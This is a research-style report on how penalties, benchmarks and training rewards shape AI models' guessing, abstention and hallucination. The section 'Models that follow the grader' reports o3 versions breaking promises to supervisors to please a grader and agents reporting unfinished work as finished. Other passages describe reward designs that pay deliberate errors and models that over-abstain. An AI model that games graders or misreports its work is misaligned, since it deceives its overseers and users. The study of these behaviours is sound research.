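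The same thing seems to happen in real exams. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 Dutch medical students who moved from a test with penalties and a "don't know" option to one with neither. Among students with similar scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one. The old scores had apparently understated what cautious students knew. The effect was about twice as strong in first-year students as in fifth-years, and reversed in some of the fifth-years. The study compared existing records, so other differences between the students may have contributed.

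Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that removing penalties from Chile's national college entry exam narrowed the gap in scores between men and women. However, penalties don't harm women's results in every exam, and the evidence that penalties make people skip questions is stronger than the evidence about who is disadvantaged by skipping them.

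The SAT stopped deducting points for wrong answers in 2016. College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) explains that the change would make the test more straightforward, remove strategies unrelated to what it measures and encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The College Board also cut the number of options from five to four. Together, the changes raised the value of a blind guess from zero to a quarter of a point on average.

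EdSurge's *Do new SAT scoring rules reward guessing* (2014) quotes the journalist Walt Hickey's objection that encouraging guesses adds statistical noise to the scores. Guessing does add noise, since a student who guesses blindly on 20 four-option questions will get five right on average but could easily get three or seven. The College Board in effect accepted some extra noise in exchange for scores that depend less on students' willingness to guess.

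That trade makes sense for an exam meant to measure knowledge, because caution distorts the result, but it makes less sense for an AI system that people will rely on. Its errors will affect them, so a test should also measure how readily it abstains, though a system can abstain too much.

### Setting the penalty from the cost of an error

To reflect real use, L should equal the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both measured relative to abstaining. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. The hypothetical figures below show how much the two penalties could differ.

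Someone reading a newsletter asks what an acronym stands for. A correct answer saves two minutes of searching, and a wrong one wastes about a minute before the reader notices that it makes no sense. L is then 0.5, so the system should answer if it is more than 33% sure.

Suppose someone moving a piano asks an AI system for the elevator's weight limit. A correct answer is worth perhaps $5, because it saves a walk to read the sign. If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to an accident costing $500,000, the average error costs $500. L is therefore $500/$5, or 100, and the system should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. This calculation is still too simple because it treats all errors alike, when overestimating the limit is far more dangerous than underestimating it.

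The penalty also depends on what happens when the system abstains. Suppose an error costs $100, and a human expert charges $5 to handle each question the system declines to answer. The formula from Chow's rule gives L = 95 ÷ 5 = 19 and a threshold of 95%. If the expert charges $50, L falls to 1 and the threshold to 50%, although an error still costs $100. If the expert charges more than $100, the system should always answer.

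OpenAI calls a penalty based on likely real-world harm ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking. A test designer can still choose a few penalties and state them in the questions so that the system can apply the right threshold. This is called an open rubric.

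Deciding when a system should answer requires a reasonable estimate of L, but choosing between two systems may not. B beats A at every penalty above 0.07, so a buyer can choose B even if they are unsure whether an error does half as much harm as a correct answer does good, or ten times as much.

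## How scores enter training and the choice of models

A scoring rule changes how an AI system behaves only if developers use the scores to train the system or to decide what to build and release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly use scores that favour guessing, and that this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. But the tendency to guess starts in pretraining, an earlier stage in which no answers are graded.

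### Why pretraining leads to plausible guesses

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. If the text contains mistakes, the model will learn some of them, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model can be expected to make errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

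Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler job of recognising valid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, such as wrong birthdays. A language model can sort the pile, because it gives every statement a probability, and any statement above a fixed cut-off counts as valid. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

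error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. It measures miscalibration, and next-word training tends to keep it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

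Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can distinguish "greetings" from "greatings" and rarely writes the wrong one. Because birthdays don't follow patterns, a model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones if that person's birthday wasn't in its training data. Its sorting error rate on such dates can approach one half, and the formula then gives an error rate near 100% for the dates it writes.

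To estimate how often a model will face such questions, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same mix will concern people the model has never read about. A model that answers those questions will get nearly all of them wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified setting, is

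hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, 20% of them one-off birthdays, and perfect calibration, the minimum comes to about 18%. With only 1,000 examples, the corrections are so large that the bound guarantees nothing. For large N it is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the share of facts seen once.

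A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model states dates far less often than the training text does, which makes its δ large. Pretraining discourages this solution because the model has to imitate text that gives dates, such as obituaries. Including some abstentions in the text does not remove the problem.

The theorem fits the fact that models get obscure birthdays wrong more often than country capitals, which appear many times in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. It explains invented book and article references less well, because websites and CVs repeat real references many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because neural networks store exact titles less reliably than databases do. They also cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship between calibration,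 hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training text.

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further and can teach it to abstain, though this makes δ larger. Whether it learns to abstain depends on what the later training rewards.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Much of this later training is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program or another model can grade. The reward usually has one value for a correct answer and another for everything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

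In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question. The training software calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the creators of SimpleQA, compare two rewards in *TruthRL*. The usual right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward gives 0 instead of −1 for abstaining. The table shows the resulting advantages for two small groups.

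| Responses in the group | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong, one abstention | Right-or-wrong | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| | Three-valued | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| One wrong, one abstention | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-valued | – | −1 | +1 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. If any response in the group is right, training discourages abstentions as much as errors. If none is right, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore reduces abstention on questions the model can sometimes answer, and does nothing to increase it on questions the model cannot answer.

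The three-valued reward favours abstaining when every attempt fails and discourages it when most attempts succeed. During training, Wei and colleagues observed that abstention rose in groups without a correct response and fell in groups that had one.

### Experiments that changed the reward

Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using the same method with each reward. They were then tested on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages when the models had to answer from memory.

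| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest overall accuracy in both models, but also the most errors, and abstention almost disappeared. With the three-valued reward, Llama made less than a third as many errors, but its accuracy was about six percentage points lower. Giving the models retrieved documents reduced errors, but the right-or-wrong versions still gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

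Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. This changes how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. The first row shows results under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
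|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rose and errors fell with each increase in the reward, as the scoring arithmetic predicts. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the change. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced errors by 20 points and correct answers by fewer than four, while raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced errors by fewer than four points and correct answers by six.

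A reward can also depend on a model's stated confidence instead of on whether it abstains. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the combined rule described earlier, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs that the model must combine to find the answer. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

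Calibration error was measured as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Both training methods started from the same pretrained model.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
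| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Adding the calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100 both on HotpotQA and on the other tests, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty about every answer.

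The reward accounts for most of the improvement, although Damani and colleagues also prompted their model to reason about its uncertainty. The same prompt reduced the ordinarily trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34, and removing the reasoning from the model trained with the Brier term raised its error only from 3 points to 9. The average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

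The calibration term must have a limited range, or the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

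### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Even a perfect model could not answer some questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't stated the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models abstained on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It counted a request for clarification or a warning about missing information as an abstention.

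AbstentionBench compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Their written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

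This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating reasoning written by other models. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, provides more direct evidence. Training on example conversations, and then on data showing which of two responses is better, mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and instruction-following, reduced abstention.

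Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a larger loss in four open models trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. After training, the models declined at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in three test sets, except for one small model, which declined 16% of the factual ones. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" could never earn a reward.

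Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with altered versions that could not be solved, for example because a necessary number was missing, and rewarded the models for declining them. After this training, the three larger models declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones, although the new training problems were all mathematical. The fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 1% to 4% of unanswerable mathematics problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, but it fell by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

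This experiment changed both the training questions and the possible rewards, so it isolates the effect of the rewards less well than the TruthRL comparison does. It does show that a reward for abstaining has little effect unless the training data contains questions on which abstaining is right. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so they do not show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

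Except for a few models in *AbstentionBench*, these experiments used small open models that are now far behind the best ones. They show that a reward can remove or restore abstention, but not how much abstention the largest current models lose, because the developers of those models combine many kinds of training.

### Models that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what earns high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. A model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that follows its developer's intentions as long as the scores match those intentions.

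To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

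The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

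The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed much less. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

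These results come mainly from coding tasks, and none of the o3 versions was the released product. The documents may also have favoured one authority in ways the researchers did not notice. Even so, the experiment suggests that a metric could affect behaviour without being part of the training reward. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may favour completion wherever it believes a grader counts completed tasks, which may help explain why agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished. The same habit could make a reward for honesty less effective, because a model might learn to be honest only when it expects the grader to reward honesty.

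### How headline scores select models

Developers also use scores to choose between versions of a model, and between the datasets and methods used to build them. Kalai and colleagues surveyed how ten of the best-known benchmarks would score the answer "I don't know". They took the benchmarks from four leaderboards (HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam), mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for that answer.

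WildBench was the only one of these benchmarks to give some credit for abstaining. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and "I don't know" probably counts as such a reply. A fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even WildBench may favour a flawed answer over an abstention.

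Other tests reward abstention. HELM's wider collection includes one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. But such tests receive less attention. OpenAI quotes the 2025 AI Index, an annual Stanford survey, as finding that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

Kalai and colleagues use a simple method of reducing errors to show how accuracy scores can affect developers' choices. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 49% to 42%. The other three models they tested, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, also made fewer errors but had lower overall accuracy. A developer who kept only changes that improved overall accuracy would reject the method for all four models.

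Repeated choices of this kind can add up to a large effect. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate models is like best-of-n sampling applied to models instead of responses, so it can select models that guess even if none was ever rewarded for guessing.

How often developers choose models by their scores is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know, but they give no records of such decisions. They show that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the surveyed benchmarks. This is evidence that developers care about the scores, but not that the scores decide which model they release.

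### How much leaderboards explain

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes the pressure of a training reward, which changes the model itself, from the pressure of a leaderboard, which affects which finished model is chosen. A benchmark exerts training pressure only if developers also train on it. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used both to train models and to compare them. Ravikumar reports that Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable tools, although the training involved no tools.

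Training and evaluation can overlap in practice, because developers can train on questions that resemble a benchmark's and mark them in the same way. Tülu 3's last stage of training used mathematics and instruction-following tasks, which several of the surveyed benchmarks also test. Changing how a leaderboard scores abstentions would change the rewards in such training only if developers copied the new rule.

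Competing developers face the same leaderboards, but their models abstain at very different rates, so leaderboards do not determine this behaviour. Ravikumar reproduces SimpleQA results from 2024 in which GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3%, though both were small, inexpensive models. Developers' current models still differ widely in how readily they guess.

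Models from a single developer also differ in how often they abstain. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA and had lower accuracy. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, the reasoning model o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of the questions, far more than GPT-4o mini, so training for reasoning does not always make a model less willing to abstain.

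Ravikumar takes this objection seriously, and accepts that training for honesty has improved abstention at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without changes to the benchmarks. He argues that such training works mainly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and that benchmarks must change to reach the cases where it is confident in a wrong answer. He calls this a conjecture, and would no longer consider benchmark reform a prerequisite if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark.

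There is much stronger evidence that scores shape models' behaviour through training than through the choice of models. Researchers have changed the reward in training and found that abstention changed too, while the case that leaderboards affect model selection rests on reasoning about incentives and on what developers choose to publish. Leaderboards that give no credit for abstaining make a cautious model look worse, but a developer can accept the lower score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

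## What happens to benchmark results when wrong answers cost points

Several groups have tested existing models under scoring rules that deduct points for errors. Unlike retraining a model under new rewards, changing a test's scoring rule doesn't require access to the model or much computing power. The deduction often changes which model ranks first. When models are told about the deduction in the question, they also answer less often, though the drop is usually smaller than the rule warrants.

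### The AA-Omniscience test

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, released the benchmark AA-Omniscience. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without searching, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

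Another model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "28.0" is incorrect, while "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

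hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a).

The net score sets L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it got wrong.

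Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its net score was about −6, higher than GPT-5's.

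Jackson and colleagues point out that the net score has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) limits the argument for penalties to factual questions. A model should never make up a fact, but an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature.

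### How the rankings changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The table shows leading models' results on both versions. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
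| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Version 1.1, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. Out of every 100 questions, Fable got about 9 more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable about 2.

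In April, GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard but came third on net score. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got nearly as many questions right with far fewer errors.

A model that guesses often can still rank first when each wrong answer loses a point. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with a net score of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. That implies it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly.

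The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5's rate was higher than GPT-5's, 86% to 81%, although it got only 37% of questions wrong, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. It knew more, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake, but it took nearly all of them. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This too is a share of the questions that the model didn't get right. (Some tiny models have rates near zero because they decline almost everything.)

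OpenAI publishes its own "hallucination rate", which is not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its announcement on launch day, lowering the rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%.

Scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience aren't comparable either. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that most models had come to answer correctly, so most models score lower on it. Fable 5.1 is an exception. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 43 on the last version 1 leaderboard and 46 on version 1.1.

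Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, which developers could train on. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publication doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

### A leaderboard that gives credit for abstaining

AA-Omniscience also makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' headline Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index uses accuracy, weighted at 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, rather than the test's net score. At least one widely followed leaderboard therefore now gives credit for abstaining, which almost none of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey by Kalai and colleagues did.

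Because the index combines accuracy with hallucination rate, a model can answer more questions correctly without raising its index score. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of leaving it blank. Its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 22 errors would now be out of 31 questions it didn't get right, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, taking about 0.11 off the index. The index would not rise, while the net score would go up by a full point.

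### Penalties applied to retrieval products

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system looks up documents before answering. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three RAG products on 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, asking each question three times. They deducted four points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but did not tell the products about the deduction.

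Each product had the same 1,000 documents, one for each question. For 18 of the questions, the document did not contain the answer. A product that relies only on its documents should decline to answer these questions, so the researchers' penalised score counts any answer to them as an error, even a true one. The accuracy columns below still count true answers as correct.

| Product | Overall accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy on attempts | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 |
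|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 17% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, but OpenAI's product scored highest at every penalty from 1 to 9 points per wrong answer. At a penalty of 9, Gemini fell to last place. The three products were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted, and differed mainly in how often they declined to answer.

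Part of the reordering comes from the rule about unsupported answers. Gemini gave 33 answers that were true but missing from the documents. If these counted as correct, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, by 0.938 to 0.929, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9. OpenAI's product would still lead at 4 and 9. Whether the rule is fair depends on how the product is used. A true answer from memory does little harm when the question is about public facts, but a model has no memory of a company's private contracts. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines a question would invent answers about them, though they did not test this.

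All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their product didn't win, and they released their records so that others can check the results. The products also had different instructions. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though its platform did not pass on that instruction.

Retrieval had a much larger effect than the choice of product. Without documents, an OpenAI model got about 56% of the questions wrong and scored −1.93 at a penalty of 4. With documents, each product got 2% to 3% wrong.

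### Stating the penalty in the question

The models were not told in any of these tests how many points they would lose for an error. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are "confident", which one model could interpret as 60% sure and another as 95%. An open rubric removes this ambiguity by stating the scoring rule in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such rules to existing benchmarks.

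Their experiment, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested the method described earlier on all of SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. Each model judges whether its own two answers to a question agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains.

They first asked the questions in the ordinary way, then added a rule that gave 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining. These are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties.

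| Model | Method | Ordinary question, no penalty | Ordinary question, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Two answers | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| | Two answers | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
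| | Two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| | Two answers | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows the loss of accuracy mentioned earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, even though its errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%. Deducting a point for each error was enough to reverse the result for all four models, even though they weren't told about the deduction. Benchmark designers who only want to stop penalising this method could therefore change the scoring and leave the questions as they are.

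Stating the rule also meant that the method raised scores at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining can't raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so in that case Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, which added only one or two points. For developers, the important result is that a system can follow the stated rule, guessing when wrong answers aren't penalised and guessing less when they are, so reducing its errors no longer lowers its accuracy.

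The rows for a single answer show the effect of stating the rule by itself. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. The instruction to guess helped Claude Opus 4.5 most, raising its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 and reducing GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4. Much of the original gap came from answers Claude had withheld.

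All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the two-answer method, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. The models were overconfident, did not apply the rule on some questions, or both.

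The two-answer method also costs more to run because it takes three steps, two to answer and one to compare. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and mention that better methods exist. They ran each model on its default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between developers.

### Whether models act on stated rewards

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how models respond to stated rewards, without changing the models themselves. Under its prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% confident. The prompt also instructs the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

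They tested three fairly small models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Their figures for coverage and errors give these shares of all questions:

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| | I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56% | 44% | 0% |
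| | I-CALM | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| | I-CALM | 22% | 23% | 55% |

Each model's errors fell by about half or more, and its accuracy fell by eight or nine points. To check whether the models had abstained on the right questions, the researchers made them guess the answers to the questions they had skipped. GPT-5 mini had abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right.

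A plainer instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked about as well on Gemini, but it led Llama to answer only 0.2% of the questions. Asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence and keeping only the most confident answers did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, with 32% of answers wrong instead of 36%.

Even with the full prompt, the models answered too often under the stated scoring rules. GPT-5 mini was right on 65% of the questions it answered, Gemini on 68% and Llama on 49%, all below the 70% needed to break even. They earned an average of 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points a question respectively, less than the 0.4 they would have earned by declining every question.

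A further test with GPT-5 mini suggests that the model wasn't calculating its expected score when deciding whether to answer. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 did reduce that share, to 28.5%. "I don't know" then earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered, yet it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

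A penalty for wrong answers and a reward for abstaining are mathematically interchangeable, so a model that calculated its expected score would respond to both. Zong and colleagues found that the reward mattered far more than the penalty. A benchmark that states a penalty may therefore partly measure how a model reacts to the wording. A designer who wants to measure the model's judgement should try more than one description of the same rule.

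### Questions without a stated threshold

Outside a test, people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions with no stated penalty have the advantage of being closer to real use. A model could adjust perfectly to every stated penalty and still guess freely when a user asks for a drug dose without saying how sure it should be.

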